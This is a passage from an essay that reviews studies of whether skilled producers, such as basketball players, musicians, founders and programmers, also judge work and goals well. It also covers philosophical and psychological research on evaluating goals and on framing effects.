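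This is mainly evidence of a difficulty gap. It doesn't show whether the students who judged arguments best also wrote the best proofs. It does suggest that judging well may be needed for writing proofs without being enough for it, which is the reverse of the relation in programming. Someone who thinks that three examples prove a theorem is unlikely to write many valid proofs, but plenty of people who know better can't write them either. If that holds more generally, a rule that only successful provers may check proofs would exclude many competent checkers.

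Recognising that examples are not enough for a proof is also an easy kind of checking. A referee of a research paper has to notice when one step doesn't follow from the last, and she may need much the same knowledge as the person who wrote it. The correlation could therefore be higher for difficult proofs than for school algebra. To measure it, a researcher would have to give the same people theorems to prove and unfamiliar proofs to check. Only some of the proofs to check would contain planted errors, because otherwise a student could get full marks by rejecting everything.

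### Comparing the tasks

| Task | What settles the right answer | Relation between producing and judging | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate displays of emotion | The emotion the person was trying to show | 0.19 on average, 0.43 in one round-robin experiment | Good scores may partly reflect conventional ideas about expressions |
| Spontaneous displays of emotion | The emotion the person was feeling | Zero | People were not trying to meet a target |
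| Lies, among the public | Whether the speaker had an instruction to lie | 0.35 and 0.47 in two experiments | Each judge heard very few speakers |
| Lies, among prisoners | Whether the speaker had an instruction to lie | No significant relation | One prison |
| Grammar | An answer key | About 0.27, estimated from two extreme groups | The first test already required judging |
| Programs | Errors in the code | Most good debuggers were good programmers, but not the reverse | The pattern is compatible with no correlation |
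| Proofs | Whether the argument is valid | Students recognised weaknesses that they couldn't avoid | Evidence about difficulty, not about who is better |

Having a known answer doesn't guarantee a strong correlation. The average for deliberate displays of emotion is 0.19, which falls inside the interval around the creativity average (0.07 to 0.20). The highest figures come from a few small experiments, whose results are the most likely to be too high by chance. So replacing a panel with a better standard can't by itself explain the difference between 0.13 and 0.47.

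The highest figures also come from tasks in which the producer is trying to influence a judge. To look convincingly afraid, or to tell a lie that people will believe, someone has to anticipate what observers will notice. Producing therefore involves more judging in these tasks than in planning a route, because how well a route works doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. A correlation of 0.4 among liars isn't enough reason to expect the same among a firm's planners.

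Checking a program or a proof is much more like the work of a professional reviewer, but the evidence on these tasks gives no reliable value for r. It does suggest that a recruiter would be wrong to assume that a good programmer can find the errors in somebody else's program, or that a person who can't write a proof can't see what is wrong with one.

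## Studies of professionals and students at work

Researchers devised tasks such as posing fear for strangers and marking five grammar tests for their studies. Studies of people at work cover judgements closer to those an organisation needs, such as which new act an audience will like or which young company will succeed. But nobody assigns people at random to be basketball players or journalists, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Since then, they have also had different practice and different reasons to care about being right.

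Most of these studies also compare groups instead of scoring each person on both skills. If the delivery firm's planners judged routes better than its accountants did, we still wouldn't know whether the planners who produce the best routes judge them better than ordinary planners do.

### Basketball players and gymnastics judges

Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, tested whether people who play basketball predict shots better than people who watch it for a living. They filmed a professional taking 12 free throws, half of which went in, and stopped each film at ten points between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds. The viewers were ten players from the Italian professional league, five coaches and five sports journalists, and ten students who had never played. After each clip they answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The last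 two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Share of definite answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The players gave more definite answers than anyone else and still made the fewest mistakes, so their lead reflects skill and not just readiness to answer. It was largest while the ball was still in the shooter's hands, when the only clues were in the movement of his body. The coaches and journalists did hardly better than the students, although they had about 17 years' experience with basketball on average and watched it for about as many hours a week as the players. (Their share of correct definite answers is lower than the students' partly because the students tended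 to wait until they could see the ball in flight.)

So years of watching seem to add little to this skill, but it is less clear that playing adds it. The coaches had played too, and had stopped about nine years earlier on average. If learning to shoot gave people a lasting ability to read a shot, half of the group of coaches and journalists should have had it. The main analysis pools the two, so we can't tell whether the coaches did better than the journalists. The players were also about nine years younger than the coaches and journalists, and people who read movement quickly may be more likely to become professionals.

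Such a large gap is also compatible with a modest correlation between shooting and predicting. The players beat the students by about 1.45 standard deviations, judging by the published statistics. If professionals are four standard deviations better at shooting than students who have never played, a correlation of about 0.34 would be enough to produce that gap. This figure is very rough because each group had ten people.

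In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues used magnetic pulses to measure how ready viewers' hand muscles were to move. At the instant the ball left the shooter's hand, the players' muscles responded more strongly to shots that were going to miss than to shots that were going in. The other groups showed no such difference. This result fits common coding, but viewers gave no answers during the experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that the response helped anyone predict.

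Predicting a free throw is also a small part of judging basketball. The experiment did not test other judgments a coach has to make, such as why a player keeps missing or which of two teenagers to sign.

Studies of gymnastics allow a better comparison in one respect, because every participant was already a judge. In *Gymnastic judges benefit from their own motor experience as gymnasts* (2012), 58 judges rated videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill were better at rating it than those who couldn't. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, since someone who can still perform on the beam has probably trained more recently and may have spent more of her life around good gymnasts.

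A later experiment did not find the same advantage. For *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018), Pizzera, Möller and Plessner showed 35 judges videos of 21 gymnasts on the vault. Judges with a higher licence did better than judges with a lower one, but being able to perform the vault themselves made no difference to how well they judged. Judges who could perform it had a gaze pattern similar to that of highly licensed judges, except that they looked more at the gymnast's feet.

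The two experiments may not conflict, because the second could easily have missed a real advantage. With 35 judges in two equal groups, an experiment would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about three times in ten. The second experiment did detect the difference between licence levels, but a licence presumably reflects practice at judging and some evidence of doing it well, so it is much closer to a direct measure of evaluation skill than a gymnast's own vault is.

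### Musicians and competition winners

Music seems to be a clear case of expert producers judging no better than anyone else. Tsay (2013), in *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance*, gave people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten international competitions, as sound only, silent video or both, and asked them to pick the winner. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026), in *When eyes outvote ears*, summarize the results. Professional musicians picked the winner 47 percent of the time from silent video and 26 percent of the time from sound alone, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. People with little or no experience of classical music had almost the same scores.

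Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, later repeated the experiment with nine of the ten original sets of clips and then with new ones. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025), in *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction ...*, used recordings of Japanese high-school brass bands playing the same pieces. Vogt and colleagues used violinists in the semi-finals of four competitions. The table shows how often people picked the winner or, for the brass bands, the one band of three that went on to the national competition.

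| Clips | People judging | Guessing | Sound only | Silent video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay's finalists | 185 with little or no experience of classical music | 33% | 28.8% | 46.4% | 35.4% |
| Tsay's finalists | 103 professional musicians | 33% | 25.7% | 47.0% | 29.5% |
| Tsay's finalists, repeated | 375 | 33% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| New clips, winner against runner-up | 300 | 50% | 44.6% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
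| Winner against someone eliminated earlier | 150 | 50% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Brass bands | 171 brass band players | 33% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 36.6% |
| Brass bands | 78 other musicians | 33% | 29.4% | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| Brass bands | 52 non-musicians | 33% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 37.9% |
| Violin semi-finalists | 104 | 33% | 35.1% | 50.5% | 38.0% |

In all of these experiments, an answer counts as correct if it matches a jury's decision, which is a consensus standard. The juries could presumably see the players as well as hear them. If lively movement swayed a jury, people watching silent video would pick its winners more often, and a musician who judged only by ear would look like a poor judge even if she was right about the playing.

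Scoring below chance is also strange. Someone who hears no difference between three pianists should pick the winner a third of the time, so people who do worse must hear a difference and prefer the losers. With only ten sets of clips, this could happen if a few runners-up sounded better than the winner during the six seconds Tsay chose, in which case good listeners would make the "wrong" choice more reliably than bad ones.

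Mehr and colleagues also tested people's musical hearing by asking whether two short melodies or rhythms were the same. Scores did not predict how often people picked the winner, even from sound alone. This is weak evidence that a trained ear doesn't help, because Mehr and colleagues gave the test only in experiments where people judging by ear did no better than guessing, which left hardly any skill to predict. When they paired winners with players whom juries had eliminated earlier, which made the differences in quality larger, people who could hear the music were right 68 percent of the time, but that experiment did not include the hearing test. The test also measures how well people hear differences, not how well they play.

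The brass band experiment gives better evidence on whether playing helps. Judging from sound alone, brass band players were right significantly more often than other musicians, and they were the only group to do better than guessing. Musicians who had never played in a brass band did no better than non-musicians. These results fit the shared-knowledge account. If playing an instrument trained a general ability to judge music, the other musicians should have done better than the non-musicians.

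The brass players' advantage was small, however. They got about six more sets right per hundred than they would have by guessing, and their scores did not differ significantly from the non-musicians'. They had also listened to far more brass bands. Most of them (137 of 171) had taken part in brass band competitions, where they presumably heard their rivals and learned who had won. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of skill at playing from that of practice at listening. It also didn't measure how well any of the participants played.

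Vogt and colleagues found that professional violinists and violists did better than non-players at picking winners from sound. But the study included only six such professionals, and each judged two sets of clips by sound, so the finding depends on 12 judgements.

### Circus creators and managers

In many companies, some people come up with ideas and others decide which to pursue. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, studied how well each group predicts the success of new ideas, using a field study of 339 circus professionals and a laboratory experiment. The professionals came from 43 countries and included creators, managers and people who did both jobs, according to INSEAD Knowledge. They and 150 people from outside the circus watched videos of circus acts and forecast how well each would do with an audience. Judging the forecasts by audience response avoids relying on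 other experts' opinions, though an act can be popular without being good.

Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss* reports that creators were significantly better than managers at predicting how well the acts would do, and that managers were no better than the outsiders. The creators had this advantage when they judged their colleagues' acts. CU Management explains that creators overestimated how well their own acts would do, and that they were better than managers at seeing value in unusual acts.

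These results don't necessarily contradict the creativity experiments in which good producers judged their own ideas more accurately than other people's, because the two kinds of study measured different things. A juggler may overestimate how well all her acts will do and still know which one is best.

Berg compared people in different jobs, which leaves open whether the most successful creators were also the best forecasters. Managers may have been ordinary judges of acts because circus companies chose them for their skill with budgets and contracts, not because they didn't create acts themselves. The creators, like the students who rated advertising ideas, may only have been more generous to unusual acts. To show skill, they would also have had to foresee which of those acts would fail.

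Berg's explanation is that creators have to explore many possibilities as well as assess them, while managers mostly assess. He therefore doubts that an organisation should separate the two jobs completely, and told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) that the trend towards people taking on several roles is probably good for forecasting new ideas.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* also quotes him as concluding that people's forecasts of new ideas will probably get worse, or at best stay the same, as they learn more about their field. That conclusion fits poorly with the shared-knowledge account. It is plausible for ideas that break with what has worked before, since a manager who knows what past hits looked like may underrate anything that looks different. It is less plausible for conventional ideas, where knowing what went wrong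 last time should help. An organisation may therefore need different people to spot familiar mistakes and to recognise promising new ideas.

### Founders who become investors

Venture capitalists invest in young companies and usually take a seat on the board. Some of them founded a company first, so they have a record of producing something and a later record of choosing what to back. *Transferable Skills?* (Gompers and Mukharlyamov, 2022) compared 825 American investors who had founded a venture-backed company with 12,195 who had not. It counted an investment as successful if the company went public or sold for more than investors had put into it.

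| Investor's background | Share of investments that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Founded a company that succeeded | 29.8% |
| Had not founded a venture-backed company | 23.2% |
| Founded a company that failed | 19.2% |

People who had never founded such a company fall between the successful and unsuccessful founders, so the company's success seems to matter rather than experience as a founder in itself. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 people who had worked at American venture firms. Over their careers, former founders or chief executives of successful startups made about 35 percent more successful investments than average, while those from unsuccessful startups made about 24 percent fewer. People who had been ordinary employees of startups showed no such differences.

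The failed founders whom venture firms hire should be unusually promising, like the mediocre salespeople who became managers. This would hide some of the relation between success at founding companies and success at investing. The result is therefore more impressive in one respect, because these founders still had the lowest success rate of all.

An investor's success depends on much more than her ability to judge which companies are promising. She also has to hear about those companies, persuade their founders to take her money, and perhaps help the companies afterwards.

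Successful founders who become investors have better access to deals. Gompers and Mukharlyamov found that 14.1 percent of the companies these investors backed had a founder who had started a company before, compared with 8.4 percent for investors who had never been founders. They also tended to join stronger firms. Almost nine in ten joined a firm that had invested in their own startup, and firms that had backed a successful startup already had better records. Comparing people within the same firm reduces the gap between successful and failed founders from 11.6 percentage points to about 8.4.

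Jackson and Strebulaev show that access to better companies can raise an investor's success rate without any change in skill. They compared investors who only just made the Midas List, the annual *Forbes* ranking of the top 100 venture capitalists, with others who only just missed it. Those who made it were about 4 to 8 percent more likely to back successful companies over the next few years. Appearing in a magazine can't have made them better judges, and the companies they already owned did not do better. The most likely explanation is that better companies wanted their money. Being known as a successful founder could easily have the same effect.

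Gompers and Mukharlyamov found that successful founders did better than investors who had never been founders, even after accounting for the firm and the visible quality of the companies. The advantage was about 5.9 percentage points in the industry where they had built their own company but only 1.6 points elsewhere, as we would expect if founders rely on knowledge of a particular business. These figures probably leave out some of their skill at judging, because noticing that a company has an experienced founder is part of choosing well, and the comparison holds founders' experience constant.

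#### Picking companies or helping them

Gompers and Mukharlyamov wanted to find out whether successful founders who become investors choose better companies or help them more. They looked for matches between investors and companies that had little to do with quality, using the fact that investors tend to back people who resemble them. For each new company, they listed the investors active in the same state, industry and half-year, then used shared schools, ethnicity and gender to calculate how likely the company was to get a successful founder as its investor. A company might have a high chance simply because a successful founder who went to the same university as its own founder was investing nearby.

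Companies that were more likely to get a successful founder as an investor for these reasons did better. The researchers infer that successful founders help companies after investing, for example by finding them staff or customers. The same analysis found no significant benefit from other investors with excellent recent records. Their results seem to come mainly from which companies they back, either because they choose well or because they are offered the best ones. If that is right, the investors whose records might reflect good judgement are mostly not former founders.

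The method assumes that resemblance affects a company's success only by determining who invests, which nobody can test. But two graduates of the same university may also work together better or share useful contacts. The estimated effect was about four times as large as the simple difference between investors, and Gompers and Mukharlyamov acknowledge that this makes it hard to divide the advantage into picking and helping. Jackson and Strebulaev say that their data can't separate the two either. They add that a 2025 paper by Gompers and Mukharlyamov found evidence of both but favoured the view that successful founders are better at identifying and winning good deals.

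Counting successful investments favours people who invest more often, and successful founders made 6.7 investments on average, compared with 4.9 for failed founders. It also gives a small success the same weight as an enormous one. Jackson and Strebulaev found that venture funds whose teams included someone from a successful startup backed more successful companies, but did not earn higher returns for their clients after fees. The fund managers may have kept the gains as higher fees, or the data on returns may be too poor to show a difference.

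A venture firm that hires successful founders benefits whether they choose well, attract good companies or give good advice. Someone hiring a reviewer needs to know which of these explains the founders' results, because a reviewer who only reads and scores proposals can't use her reputation to attract better ones or improve them afterwards. The difference between 29.8 and 23.2 percent may therefore greatly overstate how much better a successful producer would be at reviewing.

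### Practice with feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people's intuitive judgements deserve trust when two conditions hold. The situation must be regular enough to learn from, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those regularities. Neither condition requires the person to be able to do what they are judging. Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals can have real expertise in some parts of their job and none in others, as we should expect if producing and judging give people different practice.

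Differences in feedback could explain why managers forecast the success of circus acts no better than outsiders. A manager sees how audiences respond only to the acts she accepts, while a creator sees how they respond to all her own experiments, including those a manager would have rejected. The gymnastics judges' licences and the brass players' years of competitions also suggest that practice at judging helps. But none of these studies measured how much feedback people had received, so this explanation is still a guess.

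Basketball is harder to explain this way. Coaches and journalists see whether a shot goes in just as quickly as players do, and they had watched about as many hours a week, yet they predicted shots no better than students. Feedback may only help people who have already made a prediction. A player has to decide where to run before the ball leaves the shooter's hands, but a journalist can wait for the result. If this is the reason, coaches should predict as well as players after a few weeks of guessing the outcomes of paused clips and then seeing the results. If they didn't, that would be much better evidence that shooting itself teaches people to predict shots.

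Venture investing meets the conditions poorly. Investors who had not been founders made an average of 5.8 investments in careers of about 11 years. At their success rate of 23 percent, an investor has roughly a one in five chance of having no successes in six attempts, even if her choices were sound. It is hard to learn much from so few results, so any skill at choosing companies probably comes from another source, such as knowledge of an industry. Experience as a producer could therefore matter more here.

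Scientists who review papers are in a similar position. A referee may learn whether the journal accepted the paper and perhaps what the other referees thought, but that teaches her to agree with the journal and the other referees. It may take years to become clear whether the findings were right, if it ever does. A productive researcher may know more about the subject and about how experiments go wrong, but she may also have less time. If editors found that the most productive researchers wrote worse reports, they still wouldn't know whether those researchers couldn't see the flaws or hadn't spent enough time looking. Paying referees to spend a fixed amount of time on papers with planted errors would distinguish between these explanations.

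Students who grade one another can get much better feedback on their grading. In a large online course, a teacher can grade a few essays in advance, mix them in with the others, and tell each student immediately how far her grade was from the teacher's. The teacher's grade for an essay is one person's opinion, but for a mathematics or programming exercise it can be based on a known answer.

In Kruger and Dunning's experiment, students who were good at grammar also graded other people's tests more accurately, which suggests that students with higher marks would tend to grade better. Part of any such link might come from effort, since a conscientious student will probably prepare better for the exam and read her classmates' essays more carefully. Instructors could check by randomly assigning some students to practise grading with immediate feedback and the others to do the same amount of extra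 practice at writing essays. If the students who practised grading improved more as graders, training graders would matter more than choosing them by their marks.

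## Evidence on judging goals

In nearly all of the studies so far, someone else had set the goal. People forecasting how well circus acts would do with an audience, for example, didn't have to judge whether pleasing that audience was a good goal. Suppose the delivery firm proposes a rule that every van must take the fastest route, even past a school as children are leaving. Whether the firm's best route-drawers would also be the best judges of this rule depends partly on what kind of mistake people make when they adopt a bad goal.

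### Means and ends

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason to expect no connection between skill at reaching goals and skill at judging them. He argued that people can use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but that reason alone can't make them want anything. He thought a desire was unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief, such as the belief that a certain method will work. Without a false belief, even preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger would not be contrary to reason. If he was right, a planner can know everything about the roads and still want the wrong things, and her skill at finding routes is no evidence of what she wants.

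Immanuel Kant disagreed, because he thought that reason directly rules out some aims, such as those a person can achieve only by treating others merely as tools. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. He knows exactly how much the agony will hurt, so Hume could not blame a false belief. Parfit still considered the preference irrational, because it draws an arbitrary line between days. A follower of Hume can reply that the preference is very odd but not irrational.

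The dispute over whether reason can judge goals matters less for choosing judges than it might seem. If Kant and Parfit are right, people can reason well or badly about goals, but planning how to reach a goal gives nobody practice at noticing that it is arbitrary, such as one that treats Tuesdays differently from Wednesdays for no reason. If Hume is right, a goal can still depend on a false belief, and a skilled producer may be the person who notices it.

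The American philosopher John Dewey argued that people can't sensibly value an end without considering what it takes to reach it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want more. Judging a goal partly means predicting what would follow from pursuing it, and skilled producers may be better at that. If the goal is quicker deliveries, a planner who knows how drivers behave under time pressure can foresee vans speeding past school gates, which an outsider may overlook.

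How far this helps depends on how much of the judgement is prediction. Suppose a person's skill at judging goals is p × P + w × W, where P is how accurately they predict consequences, W is how well they weigh them, and p and w show how much each matters. Suppose also that P and W are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and that generation skill correlates at c with P and not at all with W. The correlation between generation skill and skill at judging goals is then

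c × p / √(p² + w²)

If c is 0.40, this is 0.28 when predicting and weighing matter equally, 0.38 when predicting matters three times as much as weighing, and 0.13 when weighing matters three times as much as predicting. Dewey's argument is therefore much stronger for goals whose consequences are hard to foresee than for goals where everyone agrees on the consequences but not on whether they would be good.

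Skill could also make someone a worse judge of goals. A planner whose reputation depends on fast routes has a reason to believe that speed matters most, so she may foresee the danger to the children but give it too little weight. In the example with equal weights, a correlation of -0.40 between generation skill and W would fully cancel the advantage from better predictions.

### Ways to score a judgement about a goal

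People disagree about values, so there is no obvious set of correct answers for judging goals, and scoring people by how closely they agree with a panel would reward conformity. But researchers can test parts of the skill without deciding whose values are right.

Researchers could give people a set of policies, half of them contradictory, and calculate d′ from their hits and false alarms. For example, a firm might promise to deliver every parcel by noon, forbid drivers to start before nine, and serve addresses four hours' drive from its only depot. People can see that the firm can't do all of this even if they disagree about the value of punctuality. This test has a known answer, but it covers only a small part of judging a goal, because policies can be consistent and still unjust, as the laws of apartheid could have been.

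Another approach is to have the goal's author judge the reviewer's objections. The reviewer predicts what would go wrong under the proposed rule, and the researcher shows these predictions to the author. If the firm's director reads about vans racing past the school and withdraws the rule, the reviewer has found a real flaw by the director's own standards. Reviewers who object to everything would find many flaws, so objections that the author dismisses have to count against them. Someone also has to check that the predicted consequences would really follow, because an author may be alarmed by a danger that isn't real.

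The method's main limitation is that it accepts the author's values. A director who didn't care about the children would dismiss even the best objection. Like validation in engineering, the method tests a target against a broader target without testing the broader one.

Researchers can also test whether a judgement stays the same when something irrelevant changes. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review, treats moral judgements as unreliable if they respond to factors that seem morally irrelevant on reflection, such as the order in which someone reads two cases. This test requires agreement only about which factors are irrelevant. It can reveal some errors, because opposite verdicts on the same goal can't both be right. But a person whose verdicts never change may still be wrong every time. A fanatic could pass the test, as could someone who rates every goal four out of seven.

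### Whether people know their own objectives

To judge a goal by what they want, people have to bring to mind what they want. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how completely people can do this. They asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. The students then saw a list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down.

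| | Business school, 62 full-time students | Business school, 70 executives on a weekend course | Internship, 28 full-time students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, already listed unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Of these, recognised only on the list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| People who had missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | Not ranked |
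| People who had missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | Not ranked |

The students choosing an internship were making a real decision and had a week to think about it, but they still missed over half of the objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of themselves.

The same thing seems to happen in companies. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen others, and combined their answers into 39 objectives. On average, each executive had mentioned 14. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the students' answers, because nobody asked each executive which objectives they personally accepted.

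Reading a list may create objectives as well as reveal them. A student might start to care about meeting interesting people only after seeing that objective on the list. To check whether the students were rating everything highly, Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees. It got an average rating of only 2.9. This makes careless rating unlikely, but it doesn't show that the missed objectives had mattered to the students before they read the list.

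Among the 62 students, the number of objectives listed unaided correlated at 0.18 with the number recognised later, which was not significant. Bond and colleagues calculated this to find out whether some students had been lazy. Lazy students would have listed few objectives and then recognised many, which would have produced a negative correlation. The figure doesn't show whether students who are good at producing goals are also good at judging them, because a student can recognise more objectives just by ticking more boxes.

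These experiments measure how completely people can produce their own goals. The students found it easier to recognise an objective than to think of it, which suggests a difficulty gap, but the experiments don't measure how well anyone judges or achieves a goal. Bond and colleagues also didn't separate means from ends. One student may want to learn more only because it will raise her salary, while another values knowledge for itself. Some omissions may therefore be failures to think of a useful step rather than a goal. The experiments also didn't test whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

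It seems easy to help people overlook fewer of their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found in *Improving the generation of decision objectives* that people listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when they saw the names of relevant categories. Challenging people to do better also helped if they were warned that they had missed something important. If forgetting is a large part of why people endorse bad goals, a good checklist could help almost any reviewer, and an organisation's choice of reviewer would matter less.

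### Moral philosophers

Moral philosophers spend their careers thinking about what is worth doing. If that practice helps, their judgements should be unusually stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with cases such as the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, someone can stop the boxcar only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. People who read about the push first are more likely to rate the two acts as morally equivalent. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the two comparison groups.

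The researchers then looked for conditions in which philosophers would do better. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Some trolley questions used a trapdoor instead of a push.

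Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that will otherwise kill 800 people. One response saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die.

| Answer | Who answered | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
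| Switching and pushing are equivalent | Everyone | 24% (switch first) | 45% (push first) |
| Switching is equivalent to pushing or using the trapdoor | Professors specialising in ethics | 26% (switch first) | 56% (switch second) |
| Switching is equivalent to pushing or using the trapdoor | Other philosophers | 42% (switch first) | 52% (switch second) |
| The gamble is better | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
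| The gamble is better | People with other degrees | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the effect of order or wording. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected than those who didn't. The ethics professors' answers shifted more than other philosophers', though this difference was not quite statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers over other people and found none, which is fairly good evidence that any advantage on these questions is slight.

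The wording of the disaster question might be relevant, because someone could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. But then the wording should have had the same effect on the second question people answered, and their answers to that one were closer to an even split. People might also learn something from the first trolley case that changes how they see the second, though this is less plausible for an ethics professor who has known both for years.

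Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later experiment did not confirm all of their earlier results. In 2012 they found that the order of the cases also affected support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62 percent endorsed it after reading the switch case first, and 46 percent after reading the push case first. In the later experiment, the figures were 59 and 62 percent. However, philosophers' views of a different principle, about harming people face to face, did vary with the cases they had read. So there is good evidence that order influences philosophers' verdicts on cases, but the evidence about general principles is mixed, and a written goal is more like a principle than a verdict on a case.

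In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. The overall effect of framing was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that will divert it towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant effect. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a real advantage for philosophers, but acknowledge that the result would not be significant after correcting for the number of effects they tested.

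All of these results are averages, so they don't rule out a group of people whose judgments are very stable. If 24 percent of people call two acts equivalent when they see the cases in one order and 45 percent do in the other, the answers of at least 21 people in 100 must depend on the order, but the other 79 could be completely stable. Each participant saw the cases in only one order, so the experiments can't identify the stable people or show whether they are better at anything else.

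This research measures stability, which is one part of judging goals, not how well people reach goals. Some indirect evidence suggests that groups that are good at finding correct answers aren't reliably more stable when values are at stake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research showing that philosophers did unusually well on maths problems that tempt people into a wrong answer, and another study showing that the wording of the disease problem swayed intelligence analysts more than college students. But this evidence compares groups across different studies. Philosophers also rarely find out whether a verdict on a dilemma was right, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary.

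### Intelligence and bias towards one's own side

Research on intelligence is another indirect test, because intelligent people tend to be better at solving many kinds of problem. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that among university students, bias towards one's own side is virtually independent of intelligence. Framing effects are also quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a question.

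In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, participants in the United States read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another car. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The difference was as large among people with above-average intelligence scores as among the rest.

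Some of this difference might be reasonable. An American may feel entitled to an opinion about what her own government should ban and hesitate to tell Germany what to do. If that mainly explains the difference, the experiment is weak evidence about whether intelligence protects people from bias. However, other kinds of experiments have also found that bias is independent of intelligence. For example, more intelligent people give more arguments when asked about a controversial issue, but hardly any more arguments against their own position.

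Restriction of range could hide a weak relation among university students, whose intelligence scores may vary less than those of the general population. But a correlation of 0.30 in the population would still be about 0.19 among students if their scores were 60 percent as spread out, and several of these experiments found no relation.

More intelligent people show less bias when explicitly told to set their beliefs aside. Researchers have found this with logic problems in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from premises, including false ones such as "all things that are smoked are good for the health". It seems that intelligent people can correct for their opinions but often don't notice that they should. If so, telling reviewers exactly what to disregard could improve their judgements of a goal more than choosing cleverer reviewers would.

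These experiments measure how fairly people treat positions they don't hold, which is another part of judging goals. They don't measure skill at reaching goals, for which intelligence is only a rough substitute. The results suggest that general ability won't create much of a link between producing solutions and judging goals fairly, at least when nobody warns people about bias.

### Reaching goals and benefiting from them

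Another approach is to ask whose goals turn out well for them. Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2013), in *A route to well-being*, scored how a random sample of Americans reasoned about social conflicts. People scored higher for wisdom if they considered the perspectives of those involved, recognised the limits of their own knowledge and looked for a compromise, among other things. Higher scorers were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships. Intelligence had no association with well-being.

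Wise reasoning is probably useful for judging goals, since someone who considers other people's perspectives is more likely to think of the children outside the school. But people score well for reasoning in a certain way, whether or not they reach the right answer, and looking for a compromise is a mistake when one side is right. Well-being may also lead to wise reasoning rather than the reverse, since contented people may find it easier to be fair in a conflict. The research is relevant to judging goals, but participants did not have to judge any, and it did not measure skill at reaching them.

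Sheldon and Kasser, in *Pursuing Personal Goals*, come closer to studying both how well people achieve goals and how well they choose them. They followed participants over a semester and found that those with stronger social and self-regulatory skills made more progress towards their goals. Progress predicted increases in well-being, especially for people whose goals suited their psychological needs, such as the need to feel that they had chosen what they were doing. For example, a student who works hard to become the lawyer her parents want may succeed but feel little better.

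This study measures how skilled people are at reaching goals and how well their goals suit them, but not how well they judge goals. Someone can have a suitable goal through luck or good advice, and someone with an unsuitable goal may know that it is unsuitable. A person's own well-being is also a narrow standard, because a goal that is good for the person who holds it can be terrible for everyone else.

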